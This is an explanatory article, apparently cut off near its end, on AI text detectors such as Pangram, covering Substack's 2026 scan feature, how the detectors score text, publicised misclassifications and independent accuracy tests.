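# AI text detectors as judges of human authorship: opacity, accountability and the case against "human-written" badges

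## What are AI text detectors, and why have publishing platforms adopted them?

An AI text detector is software that estimates, from the words alone, whether a language model wrote a text. An editor might paste in a submitted essay and get back a label such as "human", or a percentage. The detector infers this result from style, so it can't show an original source as a plagiarism checker can when a passage is copied. Publishers, literary prizes and online platforms now use these tools, and since July 2026 any reader of the newsletter platform Substack can run one on a new post.

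The leading commercial detectors are classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new items into classes. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages already marked as spam or ordinary mail, then sorts new ones. A text detector learns to sort texts into "human" and "AI" in the same way. In a tutorial, Sebastian Raschka builds a small detector that outputs a score from 0 to 100 representing how likely a text is to be AI-written.

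A detector produces a false positive if it labels a memoir that a retired teacher wrote by hand as AI, and a false negative if it labels a lightly reworded ChatGPT answer that a marketer posted as human. False positives hurt writers and false negatives mislead readers, so a company that tunes its detector to reduce one error by allowing more of the other is also choosing which group is harmed more. Pangram, whose detector Substack uses, puts its false positive rate at about one in 10,000, a figure that outsiders dispute.

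A detector is also a black box to most of the people it affects, because they can see what goes in and what comes out but not the reasons for the output. For example, a novelist who pastes in a chapter and reads "80% AI" is given no reasons to dispute.

A scan is a single check of a published text, requested by a reader or the writer, as when a subscriber opens a menu above a post and asks for its percentage. A badge is a visible mark identifying a text or book as written by a human. GPTZero, another detection company, awarded a "Certified Human" badge to Substack authors if its detector rated at least 90% of their recent posts as human-written. Other badges rely partly or wholly on the writer's declaration.

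The early detectors were poor. OpenAI released a classifier in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT. By the company's own figures, it caught only about a quarter of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. OpenAI withdrew it that July, citing its low accuracy. A much-cited paper from the same year tested 14 tools and found them "neither accurate nor reliable", according to Indicator, a publication about digital deception. The 14 did not include Pangram, which Max Spero and Bradley Emi founded only that year. By 2025 the better commercial products had improved a great deal. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026), a profile of the company in the Columbia Journalism Review, cites a University of Chicago study from 2025 that found almost no errors of either kind on medium-length and long passages.

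Pangram now has deals with NewsGuard, which rates news outlets, PubShield, which checks manuscripts for AI use and plagiarism, and the content moderation company Tremau. The World History Encyclopedia, which accepts neither AI-generated nor AI-assisted articles, uses Pangram to assess submissions. Its editors say they adopted it because they were finding it increasingly hard to recognise AI writing themselves.

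### What Substack introduced

Substack hosts newsletters, many of them paid, and runs a social feed of short posts called notes. On 21 July 2026 its chief executive, Chris Best, announced the partnership with Pangram in a post titled "Against Claudefishing". The word combines Claude, the name of Anthropic's language model, with catfishing, which means luring someone online with a false identity. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight ‘Claudefishing’* describes it as the moment a reader realises that a post they admired for its human voice came from a bot.

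Racket News, a Substack publication, reprinted the announcement's main rules. Readers can scan posts, notes, replies and comments that are longer than 100 words and were published on or after launch day. The analysis appears "only to those who request it". McPhee (2026), in *Substack promotes human content with ‘scan for AI’ feature*, gives the cut-off as 4.30pm on 21 July and explains that web readers open the drop-down menu at the top right of a post, select "scan for AI text" and receive a percentage. The feature launched on the web and iOS, and reached Android within days.

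Under these conditions, the scan can't check anything published on Substack before that afternoon, or the typical short comment. Only the person who requests a scan sees the percentage, so the post carries no public mark, and one subscriber may know the result while another doesn't. But people already publish detector results on social media to name and shame writers, as the Reuters Institute describes, and anyone who runs a Substack scan could do the same with a screenshot.

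Writers can run Pangram on their own drafts before publishing and write a "How I make this" statement about their process, which readers see whenever they scan one of the writer's texts. Substack collected some of the first examples in a post later that week. One writer always produces the first draft and uses AI in editing, "mostly for clarity". Another, whose first language is not English, describes AI as a copy editor that shapes the prose and leaves the substance alone. A third writes only, "No AI to see here darlings!" The statement can explain things that a percentage can't, but its accuracy depends on the writer's honesty.

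A writer can also disable detection on a post, before or after publication. Readers who then request a scan see a notice that AI detection is unavailable, as the technology blog techtrenches.dev points out, so opting out is visible to them. A writer who believes a scan is mistaken can report the scan and remove it.

Substack changed one of these rules during launch week. At first, writers had to run the scan before they could choose "disable detection" in the box with the result. After complaints, the company let them disable detection without scanning the post or dealing with Pangram. They still had to do so one post at a time, although one newsletter writer, haverin, had asked in *This is the Line* for a single switch covering a whole publication.

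A scan's effect on a writer's reach matters at least as much to people who live from subscriptions. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*, a Substack spokesperson said that the tools "do not impact discovery on the platform", meaning the feed and recommendations through which new readers find a writer. The spokesperson also said the company did not intend them to prohibit or penalise AI-assisted writing. That describes the feature at launch, but Substack is also considering settings that would let people state their preferences about AI in replies and recommendations, according to *Substack导入AI检测工具Pangram* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from IT之家. If the recommendations setting used scan results, a verdict would begin to affect who sees a post.

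### The case for checking

Best objects to a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, especially when they give their attention to "something with no human thought on the other end". He does not argue that AI prose is bad. He told readers that Substack uses AI to write software and do research, and that writers should be free to choose their tools.

The argument is that a newsletter subscription pays for one particular person's knowledge and judgement, and even a free newsletter takes time to read. Anyone who wants a language model's view can get it directly, usually at no charge. Best wrote, "But when I want Claude's opinion, I'll ask Claude." Spero, Pangram's chief executive, makes the same point about newsletters that their authors have not bothered to write: "why should I read it?" In an interview for 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*,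 he called AI content "a tax on readers' time".

If readers are paying for a person's writing, a post that a model wrote and a person signed deceives them, however good it is. "Against Claudefishing" opens with the essayist Freddie deBoer making roughly this argument. He wants other humans to be behind the art he consumes, and he considers being fooled about it a con. Citing him is awkward for Substack because he had published a long attack on Pangram's reliability two days earlier, as techtrenches.dev noticed. His views are still consistent, since someone can believe that undisclosed AI writing cheats readers and also doubt that Pangram can identify it.

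Finally, Best argued that readers who can't be sure a post is genuine lose faith in authors generally, which puts writers' incomes at risk, even those of careful AI users. He added, "Platforms that reward fakeness will create a race to the bottom." His reasoning seems to be that a post can be generated in minutes, while a researched one takes days. As long as readers cannot tell them apart, both earn about the same attention, and the person who generates posts can publish many more of them. Readers who notice that something is wrong start to distrust all writers, including honest ones, and those whose work costs the most to produce are the first who cannot afford to continue. On this view, a scan protects human writers because it lets them show a difference that readers would pay for.

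Some of the pressure for the partnership came from Jasmine Sun, a former Substack product manager who covers AI for The Atlantic and has a Substack with more than thirty thousand subscribers. She told CJR that "every time I ran into someone from Substack" she urged them to work with Pangram. After telling Best the same at a Substack event, she introduced him to Spero in June 2026. She had been at a dinner hosted by Pangram the night before the event.

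Nobody involved hides the commercial motive. Axios ran its story under the headline *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans*, and Racket News considers a flood of generated text a direct threat to the income of a company that sells human writing. Although self-interest does not make the argument wrong, it helps explain why Substack moved first, while its competitor Beehiiv permits AI as long as it supports the creator's "original voice" and meets some conditions on quality.

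The claim about deception depends on what readers expect, and their expectations differ. In the Reuters Institute's survey of six countries, one third of respondents said they were comfortable with AI writing the text of an article. Monica Hebert, a Substack author who discloses her use of AI, objected under Best's announcement that "the presence of AI does not prove the absence of a human", because the memories and final judgement in her posts are her own. Best's reply to such cases is that people "should know what they're getting", and a writer like Hebert can tell them in a disclosure statement. Scanning needs a separate justification, and the obvious one is enforcement. Somebody who means to deceive will leave the statement blank or lie in it, and the reader then has nothing else to go on. A detector can partly fill that gap, but it cannot settle Hebert's point, since Substack itself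 concedes that Pangram cannot detect whether real care went into a piece.

Best's warning about a race to the bottom concerned what platforms reward, and platforms with a feed reward posts largely through ranking and recommendation. Substack changed neither. Techtrenches.dev mainly criticizes Substack for this, saying that the company spent years advising writers to post often in order to grow and then gave readers a tool for inspecting the writers. By contrast, a LinkedIn executive announced that the network would detect AI-generated posts with its own algorithm and rank them lower, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. There is a fair reason for caution about automatic penalties, since writers would lose readers with each false positive even if nobody had asked for a scan. Substack's restraint protects writers from the detector's mistakes, but it also means that the feature can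 slow the race only if many readers check posts and act on what they find.

### How much published text is AI-written

The urgency of the problem depends on how common AI text has become. Defenders of detection most often cite figures from a report that Pangram published on 9 July 2026, twelve days before Substack's launch. In April the company had released a Chrome extension that checks social media posts as the user scrolls. Some users agreed to share their results, and Pangram analysed 1,002,627 posts from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. It counted each post once and left out anything under 50 words. The sample shows what these users saw in their feeds, so it reflects readers' experience better than a count of all uploaded posts would.

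Across the whole sample the average AI rate was 13.8%. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the posts and 62% of the AI content that the detector flagged. On Substack, 21.9% of posts came back as either AI-generated or AI-assisted. The Decoder reproduced Pangram's breakdown of the posts that the detector classed as fully AI-generated:

| Platform | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
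| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |

Substack's 21.9% and LinkedIn's "over 40%" are often compared, but they measure different things. The Substack figure covers posts of every length and includes those written with AI help, while the LinkedIn figure counts only long posts that the detector classified as entirely AI-written. By that stricter measure, the detector flagged about 10% of long Substack posts, a quarter of LinkedIn's rate. Substack was also the only one of the five platforms where longer posts were slightly less likely to be flagged as AI. Roughly half of the 21.9% must therefore be AI-assisted writing, which is how Hebert and the author who uses AI as a copy editor would describe their own work. A flag also does not establish deception, since the writer may have told readers about the AI.

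Fandom Pulse's *Many Substack Publishers Are Using AI in Their Publications* reports that 45.4% of the roughly 2,000 publishers in Substack's own survey said they used AI. Unlike a scan, the survey also counts publishers who use AI only for research or administration.

Pangram's sample consists of volunteers who installed an AI detector, who are hardly typical. Spero considers the results a "lower bound" because such people are more likely than others to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but people may also install a detector because their feeds are already full of AI text. Detector errors are a smaller concern at this scale. Even if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human posts, a hundred times the rate Pangram states, those errors would account for only about one percentage point of the 13.8%. But an error rate that barely changes the average can still be ruinous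 for the writers who are wrongly flagged, so prevalence figures are little help in deciding whether to trust a particular scan.

The larger reservation is that Pangram's own detector produced all of these percentages, and Pangram sells the remedy for the problem they describe. Best then used the LinkedIn figure in his announcement to explain why Substack needed Pangram. The best-known figure for the press comes from a study that University of Maryland researchers wrote with members of Pangram's staff. They used Pangram to examine 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025 and found AI text in more than 9% of them, CJR reports. That figure includes articles that a model wrote only in part, so the share written entirely by AI is lower.

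PPC Land cites Pangram's report alongside a January 2026 analysis by Originality.ai, a competing detection company, which classed 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts as likely AI. Those posts came from 99 influential profiles. The Pew Research Center, a polling and research organisation that does not sell AI detectors, has studied the wider web. Its paper *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used a detector to analyse almost half a million English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among the pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over one third.

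Pew's researchers are independent, but they too used a Pangram detector, a version called Open Pangram that the company lets others download and run. The archive they sampled includes pages from before ChatGPT existed, which provides a check on the detector. In samples from 2021, it flagged about 1% of pages on .com addresses. A few of those pages may have contained real machine text from older systems, but the rest must be false positives. By the first half of 2026, the share on .com had risen to 9.4%, an increase that a constant false-positive rate cannot explain. On .gov addresses, the share went from 0.4% to 0.8%, or about five of the 669 pages in the latest sample, which is too close to the background rate to show anything.

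Counts of simple verbal habits are the only ones that don't rely on a classifier. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had about doubled in frequency since 2023, and that constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. On Substack, the writer Karen Spinner checked some 16,800 posts for one construction that models overuse and found it about five times as common as before ChatGPT, techtrenches.dev reports. Newsletters founded after late 2022 used it more than twice as often as older ones. People who read a lot of AI prose may pick up its habits in their own writing, so these counts are better evidence that AI text is spreading than of how much of it there is.

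## How does a classifier decide that a text is human?

Early detectors classified a text by how predictable its words were. Most commercial products now use a neural network, which learns the differences between human and AI prose during training.

### Perplexity and burstiness

A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and then picking, mostly, from the likelier ones. Its output therefore tends to consist of words that another language model would also rate as likely. To exploit this, a detector runs a language model over the finished text, looks up the probability of each word given the words before it, and combines these probabilities into a single number called perplexity:

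$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{-1/n}$$

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words. A perplexity of 2 means that each word was, on average, as hard to predict as a coin toss, and a perplexity of 20 means that it was as hard as guessing among twenty equally likely words.

Suppose the four words of one sentence have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04 and the perplexity is about 2.2. In another sentence, the writer picks an odd verb and an odder noun, and the probabilities are 0.5, 0.02, 0.1 and 0.01. The product falls to 0.00001 and the perplexity rises to about 17.8. A detector with a perplexity cut-off of 8 would label the predictable sentence AI and the odd one human.

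Burstiness is how much predictability varies within a text. If three sentences have perplexities of 2, 18 and 7, their average is 9 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 6.7. For three sentences at 4, 5 and 3, the average is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.8. People tend to mix plain and surprising sentences more than models do, so low perplexity together with low burstiness counts as a sign of AI. The research institute Epoch AI associates this pair of measures with GPTZero and contrasts it with Pangram's trained classifier.

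Other detectors use the same probabilities differently. DetectGPT, for example, makes many slightly altered versions of a text and checks whether the original is more probable than they are. If it is, that is evidence that a machine wrote the text (Las Vergnas, 2026, *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*).

These methods can misjudge human writing because plenty of it is predictable. A standard cover letter has low perplexity whoever wrote it, and so does a famous speech that appeared many times in the model's training data. *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer's attack on the company's detector, still credits Pangram with abandoning perplexity for this reason. In Pangram's own test, two probability-based detectors wrongly flagged 12% and 13% of about 2,000 human texts, while Pangram 3.2 flagged none.

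### Learning from pairs of texts

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) trained a classifier simple enough to follow by hand. They measured 14 features of each text, including vocabulary variety, share of punctuation and average sentence length. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the text is AI-written. Training adjusts the weights until these probabilities match the known labels as closely as possible.

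With 45,000 texts from five kinds of writing and eight language models, this classifier was right more than 90% of the time in almost every setting. The exception was text from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, where accuracy dropped to 79%. Two features were useful throughout, and AI texts scored higher on both. One was variety of vocabulary, and the other was entropy, which here means how evenly a text uses its different words. AI prose can score high on both and still be predictable, because a model can avoid repeating itself while choosing the expected word every time.

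A neural network works from the text itself instead of a list of features. Training adjusts its weights, few of which correspond to a writing habit that anyone could name. The two models in Open Pangram, the version that Pew used, have 355 million and 3 billion weights. Pangram made both by training general language models further on labelled texts.

If all the human texts used in training were restaurant reviews and all the AI texts were school essays, the network could separate them by subject and learn nothing about authorship. *Interpreting Pangram* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how Pangram avoids this. The company starts with texts that people are known to have written and gives each one to a language model, which writes a new text on the same topic. A human review of a noodle bar is paired with an AI text about a noodle bar, so the two differ mostly in style. Pangram also has the model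 edit parts of the human originals, so that the training data includes mixed texts.

According to Pangram, training on such pairs could not raise accuracy from 99% to 99.999% because the initial dataset did not hold enough information. The company therefore turned to hard-negative mining, where a "negative" is a human text and a "hard" negative is one that the network mistakes for AI. Pangram runs the trained network over large collections of human writing, so any AI verdict must be a mistake. It adds the misjudged texts to the training set, labeled as human, then trains the network again and repeats the cycle several times. For example, if the first version mistook stiff corporate announcements for AI writing, the next would train on many announcements labeled as human.

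This probably explains much of the improvement over the detectors of 2023. But the search can only find mistakes in the collections that Pangram searches, and a style that is rare in those collections will get few corrections. Someone also has to know that the texts are human, which is easiest with writing from before ChatGPT.

### When a person writes and a model edits

Pangram cites an OpenAI finding that in two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to modify text they supplied. The labels "human" and "AI" are both partly wrong for the resulting texts. Pangram's researchers therefore developed EditLens, which scores a text from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully AI-generated).

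To produce training examples, Pangram had language models edit human texts and used cosine distance to measure how much each edited version differed from its original. A program converts the two versions into long lists of numbers, treats the lists as arrows, and subtracts the cosine of the angle between them from 1. Nearly identical texts give arrows that point in nearly the same direction, so the distance is close to 0. To check the measure, Pangram hired three people with long exposure to AI text to pick the more heavily edited of two versions, and their choices generally matched it.

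The network was then trained to predict that distance using only the edited versions, because a teacher who runs the detector has the student's submission but no earlier draft. An EditLens score therefore estimates how much a text differs from an original that the detector never receives.

Turning the score into a label requires cut-offs. For Open Pangram, the company looked for a lower one that best separated human texts from all others and an upper one that best separated AI texts from all others. "Best" meant the highest F1 score, a figure that balances how many of the target texts a detector catches against how many of its catches are correct. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, set out the bands for the commercial version that was current in early July 2026:

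| Score | Label |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Human |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | Lightly AI-assisted |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | Moderately AI-assisted |
| 0.75 and above | AI |

Pangram concedes that the borders between its four labels are "more of an art than a science", as The Decoder reported when the labels first appeared in Pangram 3.0. At that time only paying users could see all four. Free accounts showed lightly assisted text as "Human" and moderately assisted text as "AI-generated", so a little more copy-editing by a model could change a text's label from "Human" to "AI-generated".

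The detector is also least accurate on edited text. Pangram reports that version 3.2 made no errors on a test set of purely human and purely AI texts, but that its accuracy fell to 92% when edited texts were added. Scores varied with the kind of edit when the company ran Open Pangram on texts revised with Grammarly, a writing assistant. The instruction "Fix any mistakes" left scores close to those of human text, while "Make it more detailed" raised them.

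In August 2026 Shan and colleagues found that AI editing leaves a different statistical pattern in a text from full AI generation. They had three language models edit about a thousand human originals under 31 different instructions, producing 273,420 texts. If editing had the same effects as generation, only weaker, variety of vocabulary and entropy should both have risen a little. Variety did, but entropy fell. The strongest sign of editing was a change in lexical density (the share of words that carry content, unlike "the" and "of"), which had contributed little to recognising fully generated text.

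The 14 features could therefore separate edited texts from generated ones, but they were much less useful for separating edited texts from untouched human ones. Neural detectors built for the purpose were better at identifying whether a model had edited a text at all, and combining the two methods worked better still. So a detector trained only on fully generated text may do badly on a human draft that a model has polished, however accurate it is on text like its training data.

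A single editing score also doesn't show what kind of editing took place. *MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, September 2026) splits the score into scope, the share of words that AI editing affected, and intensity, the average size of the change to those words. Multiplying the two gives the overall amount of editing. A model that lightly edits 80% of the words, at an intensity of 0.25, gets the same result of 0.2 as one that completely rewrites 20% of them, though most editors would regard these as very different ways of using AI.

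To train their detector, Bao and colleagues lined up each edited text with its original and marked every word in the edited version as kept, substituted or inserted, so deleted words went unmarked. The finished detector needs only the edited text. Given a random edited word and a random untouched one, it scores the edited word higher about 88% of the time. That is accurate enough to show where editing is concentrated, but not to support an accusation over a particular phrase. Its estimates of how heavily a model changed each substituted word are weaker, correlating at only 0.38 with the reference values.

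Bao and colleagues' detector ranked whole texts by amount of editing in nearly the same order as EditLens. Some of this agreement is expected because they trained it on the EditLens data. The score's response to further edits is more informative. The score rose when a model edited a text again, fell when people edited AI text, and barely changed when people edited other people's writing.

Analyzing a text's wording more precisely can't show who did the thinking. Las Vergnas imagines two researchers, one of whom lets a model construct an argument and accepts it unread, while the other develops the same argument through long and critical discussion with the model. Both then ask the model to write it up and receive identical wording, so any detector must give both texts the same score.

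### How segment verdicts become a percentage

Detectors such as Pangram 3 divide a longer document into segments and give each one a score and a label. The percentage reported for each label is the share of the document that received it. In a sample result from Pangram's *Inference API*, a guide for programmers, seven of the ten segments are labelled AI-generated, two AI-assisted and one human, and the reported figures are 70%, 20% and 10%.

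Pangram tells users that a score of 30% on a ten-page paper likely means that about three pages show patterns typical of a language model. It does not mean there is a 30% chance that the author used one. By the same logic, "100% AI" means that every segment was classified as AI, not that those classifications are certain to be right. Pangram shows confidence separately, but deBoer complains that in his experience a notice appears only when confidence is high.

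Pangram has contributed to the confusion. In an earlier post about Meta's Llama 4 models, it described its results as AI "with 100% confidence" and explained that the display always rounded this down to 99.9% because nobody can be completely sure. The percentage did stand for confidence in that version, but anyone who still reads it that way is misreading the current one.

A score of "100% AI" also doesn't always mean that a model wrote all the words, partly because of how segments are counted. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) used Pangram 3.3 on entire books and counted every segment with any label other than "Human Written". A book with 40 such segments out of 200 scored 20%, which was classed as "light" AI text. Anything above 25% was "substantial". A lightly assisted segment counted as much as a fully generated one, so a novel could in principle score 100%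 if its author wrote every paragraph and had a model tidy up every page.

Where the segment boundaries fall can also affect the result. Two days after releasing Pangram 3.3, the company changed how it divides documents of more than 450 words. Masrour and colleagues note that the underlying model stayed the same, yet a long essay could now get a different result because its paragraphs had been grouped differently.

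### Freddie deBoer's tests

DeBoer ran into these problems in July 2026, when someone accused him of using AI for part of a year-old essay about writers he admires. The accuser had pasted a section of about 300 words on Ta-Nehisi Coates into Pangram, which rated it 100% AI with high confidence. DeBoer, who says he never uses AI in his writing, got the same result. He then paid for a licence and submitted the full essay of about 5,000 words. Pangram rated it 100% human, also with high confidence, even though it contained the section on Coates. When he cut that section into smaller pieces, Pangram rated those 100% human too.

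The three results could have occurred without a malfunction, because the detector assessed different stretches of text each time. The Coates section probably formed one or two segments when submitted alone. Within the essay, the segment boundaries may have fallen elsewhere, grouping parts of the section with the surrounding paragraphs. But the results cannot all be correct about authorship. If a model had written those 300 words, it would have written 6% of the essay, and the correct result would have been 94% human. Either the short scan wrongly flagged deBoer's writing as AI or the long one missed some AI text, so one of the two high-confidence verdicts was wrong whether or not he wrote the section himself.

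In another test, deBoer added three ChatGPT sentences, 71 words in all, to a 239-word paragraph of his own from 2017. AI text made up 23% of the result, but Pangram reported 100% AI with high confidence. He also found that AI text could pass as 100% human if he hid it inside a longer human piece, and that his own words could be flagged if he surrounded them with AI text. He never got a mixed result in dozens of such trials.

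Spero replied in the comments and largely accepted the criticism. He explained that Pangram 3.3 works on segments of roughly 150 to 350 words and labels a whole segment as AI if it contains major signs of AI writing. "I know this is not ideal," he wrote, and promised changes in the next version.

His explanation fits the numbers. A text of 310 words can be a single segment, and if that segment is classified as AI, the result is 100%. A single segment can't produce 23%. This also helps explain why deBoer kept getting 0 or 100, at least on short texts. EditLens does have labels for assisted writing, but its training examples were human texts that a model had edited throughout, whereas deBoer had added an AI ending to an untouched human paragraph.

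Pangram accepts texts as short as 50 words, but deBoer argues that it should refuse texts too short for a reliable verdict, or at least prominently display low confidence. Spero agreed that a 100% result on a 5,000-word essay carries much more weight than the same result on one paragraph, and said he was still working out how to convey this to users.

DeBoer and Spero differed most over deliberately provoked errors. DeBoer spent about fifteen minutes writing a hundred-word paragraph claiming that free school lunches lead to communism, and Pangram classified it as 100% AI with high confidence. Spero answered that people can induce errors in any classifier, just as a traveller can pack a gun-shaped object to set off an airport scanner or a prankster can paint a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. He wants such cases kept separate from how often the detector misclassifies the work of ordinary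 writers.

He is right that one contrived paragraph is weak evidence about that rate. But deBoer argues that it shows what the detector responds to, which is features of prose that a person can produce deliberately and that some people produce by habit. He compares the detector to a bridge that fails under a load that some trucks carry every day. How well the comparison fits depends on how many people naturally write like his paragraph, which his experiment could not measure.

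### What Pangram 4 changed

Pangram released version 4 on 29 July 2026, ten days after deBoer's essay. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) lists among its advances that it is better at finding the boundary between human and AI passages and at recognising AI assistance scattered through a text. These changes address the fault Spero had conceded.

*Pangram 4* (Utomo, 2026), a guide from a company that sells an AI blog writer, explains the technical details that Pangram published. The detector now reads a document in overlapping windows of 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so each window holds somewhat under 400 English words. For each token in a window, it estimates whether the token is human, AI-assisted or AI-generated. It averages the estimates where windows overlap, then selects the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole document.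 Finally, it rounds the labels to complete sentences, with a minimum stretch of about two sentences. The detector therefore uses each window as context for its verdicts and no longer has to give every word in the window the same one.

The percentages are now based on the number of characters under each label. A document counts as human if at least 90% of its characters are labeled human, and as AI if at least 80% are labeled AI-generated. Any other document counts as "Mixed".

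In theory, this fixes the test with the 2017 paragraph. ChatGPT's three sentences are long enough to get their own label, and a correct result would be about 23% AI with an overall verdict of "Mixed". The result for the long essay would change less. Even if Pangram 4 flagged the whole section on Coates, the essay would still be rated 94% human and labeled "Human", and the flag would appear only in the breakdown. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of deBoer's texts, so it is unknown whether the new version labels them correctly.

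Some of the new numbers can be misread in new ways. Pangram 4 calculates its AI assistance score by adding the estimated probability that a passage is AI-generated to half the probability that it is AI-assisted. A score of 0.62 could come from a 62% probability that the passage is AI-generated and a 38% probability that it is human, or from probabilities of 40% for AI-generated, 44% for AI-assisted and 16% for human. Utomo quotes Pangram's warning that the confidence rating is "not a calibrated probability estimate". A "high" rating means that the model's estimates clearly favoured one labelling over the others, but it does not show how often such verdicts are correct.

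The surrounding text still matters, because the estimate for each word depends on the rest of its window. In *Pangram 4 review*, Kharisma (2026) quotes the company's acknowledgement that a passage can get one verdict alone and another inside a longer document. The Decoder reported that Pangram 3 remained available until 30 September, so during Pangram 4's first two months users could also get contradictory results from the two versions. A percentage posted in August could have come from either one.

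Las Vergnas saw the effect of context in informal trials for an article published in November 2026. The reports he reproduces are from Pangram 4.1, released in October. When he rearranged the paragraphs of an AI-written text without altering a sentence, its AI score dropped from 89% to 79% in one order and 65% in another. Removing four subheadings from a French translation by GPT lowered the score from 50% to 32%. After he revised and extended a colleague's academic text with GPT, unchanged sentences moved to a different category.

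These trials cover a handful of texts, without repeated runs or complete records of the settings, and Las Vergnas does not present them as a measure of accuracy. Pangram also excludes AI translations from the uses it recommends. But editors routinely rearrange paragraphs, and doing so doesn't change who wrote the sentences. The trials show that deBoer's broader complaint, that the verdict on a passage depends on the text around it, also applies to a later version than the one he tested.

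Spero still describes text that mixes AI material with human revisions as the hardest case, according to EconoTimes' *Pangram CEO Says AI Detector Struggles With Mixed Human-AI Text* (December 2026). He said a passage written entirely by AI may score below 100% AI, but he expects one written without AI to score 100% human. Writers can test that expectation on their own work by scanning a passage by itself and then within the full piece.

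## How often are the verdicts wrong, and what follows for one accused writer?

DeBoer's contradictory results prove that Pangram makes mistakes, but they don't show how often. Measuring that requires many texts whose authorship is certain. For human writing, Wheeler's *pangram is good* (2026) recommends text from before 2022, like the old web pages Pew used to check its detector. False negatives are harder to measure. Testers have language models write texts and count how many pass as human, so the result depends on which models they use and what they ask them to write.

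A single accuracy figure can hide both rates. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test, as the linguist Emily Bender (2026) explains in *Pangram is not an oracle*. If one text in ten came from a model, a program that called every text human would be 90% accurate without detecting any of the model's texts.

### What outside testers found

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020. About half were excerpts from novels, and the rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants. Four language models then wrote a counterpart to each passage, similar in length and content. Neither economist had financial ties to the detection companies.

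Jabarian and Imas tested detectors with the cut-off for an AI verdict set at a score of 0.5. Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.ai about 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and an older open-source detector 95%. Pangram missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them, while Originality.ai missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. Jabarian and Imas also report results with cut-offs tuned to each genre, but they used the same passages for tuning and testing. Pangram's tuned cut-off was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. Somebody who scans a newsletter has no such tuning, so the results at a fixed cut-off better indicate what they can expect.

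A school that fears false accusations and a shop that wants to clear out fake reviews need different cut-offs, so Jabarian and Imas propose a "policy cap". An institution first sets the highest false positive rate it will tolerate. It then adjusts each detector's cut-off until the rate on a sample of human texts is within the cap. It can then fairly compare how much AI text each detector still catches, even if the detectors' scores mean different things.

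Under the strictest cap on false positives, 0.01%, Pangram still missed only about 1% of the AI passages from most of the models. The test used 1,992 human passages, so a single error would be a rate of 0.05%, and meeting the cap meant making no errors. That result is impressive, but it doesn't show that Pangram's false positive rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

Epoch AI ran a smaller test in June 2026 with newer language models and newer versions of the three commercial detectors. The institute collected 495 human-written passages of about 500 words from 99 well-known authors, split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, so Originality.ai's error rate was about 10% for fiction and 1% for everything else.

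Epoch AI also had three models write 297 passages imitating the human authors, and another 297 on the same topics from simple prompts, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. Pangram caught all the passages from simple prompts, GPTZero missed two and Originality.ai missed one. Of the imitations, Pangram missed 10%, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. Scientific prose was the hardest to catch, and Pangram missed almost half of the scientific passages by Google's Gemini. Some of Pangram's misses were "Mixed" verdicts, which Epoch AI counted as failures because a model had written the whole passage. Counting them as catches lowers Pangram's miss rate on the imitations to 6%.

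Pangram 4.1, the October version, caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents in *Frontier models need only one text* (2026). Rewriting can defeat detectors, so such figures are weak evidence of how often detectors catch people determined to hide their use of AI.

Teachers can run the same kind of check on their own files. Joseph Reagle, in *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, sampled reading responses that students wrote for his course over seven years. Pangram rated all 278 responses from before ChatGPT's launch as human. The share it flagged as AI or mixed rose from 6% to 42% in later terms, then dropped back to 6% in spring 2026, when Reagle scanned every response and gave zeros for AI writing. He doesn't know whether his students stopped using AI or learned to hide it.

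Detectors were worse at recognizing human writing two years earlier. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* (2024) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, on 500 application essays that students had sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022. The detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of the essays as AI-written, in some cases with near-total certainty.

### What a clean result proves

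A test with no errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If a detector wrongly flags a share *p* of all human texts, the chance that it clears *n* of them in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually ask how high *p* could be before a clean run becomes a surprise, meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

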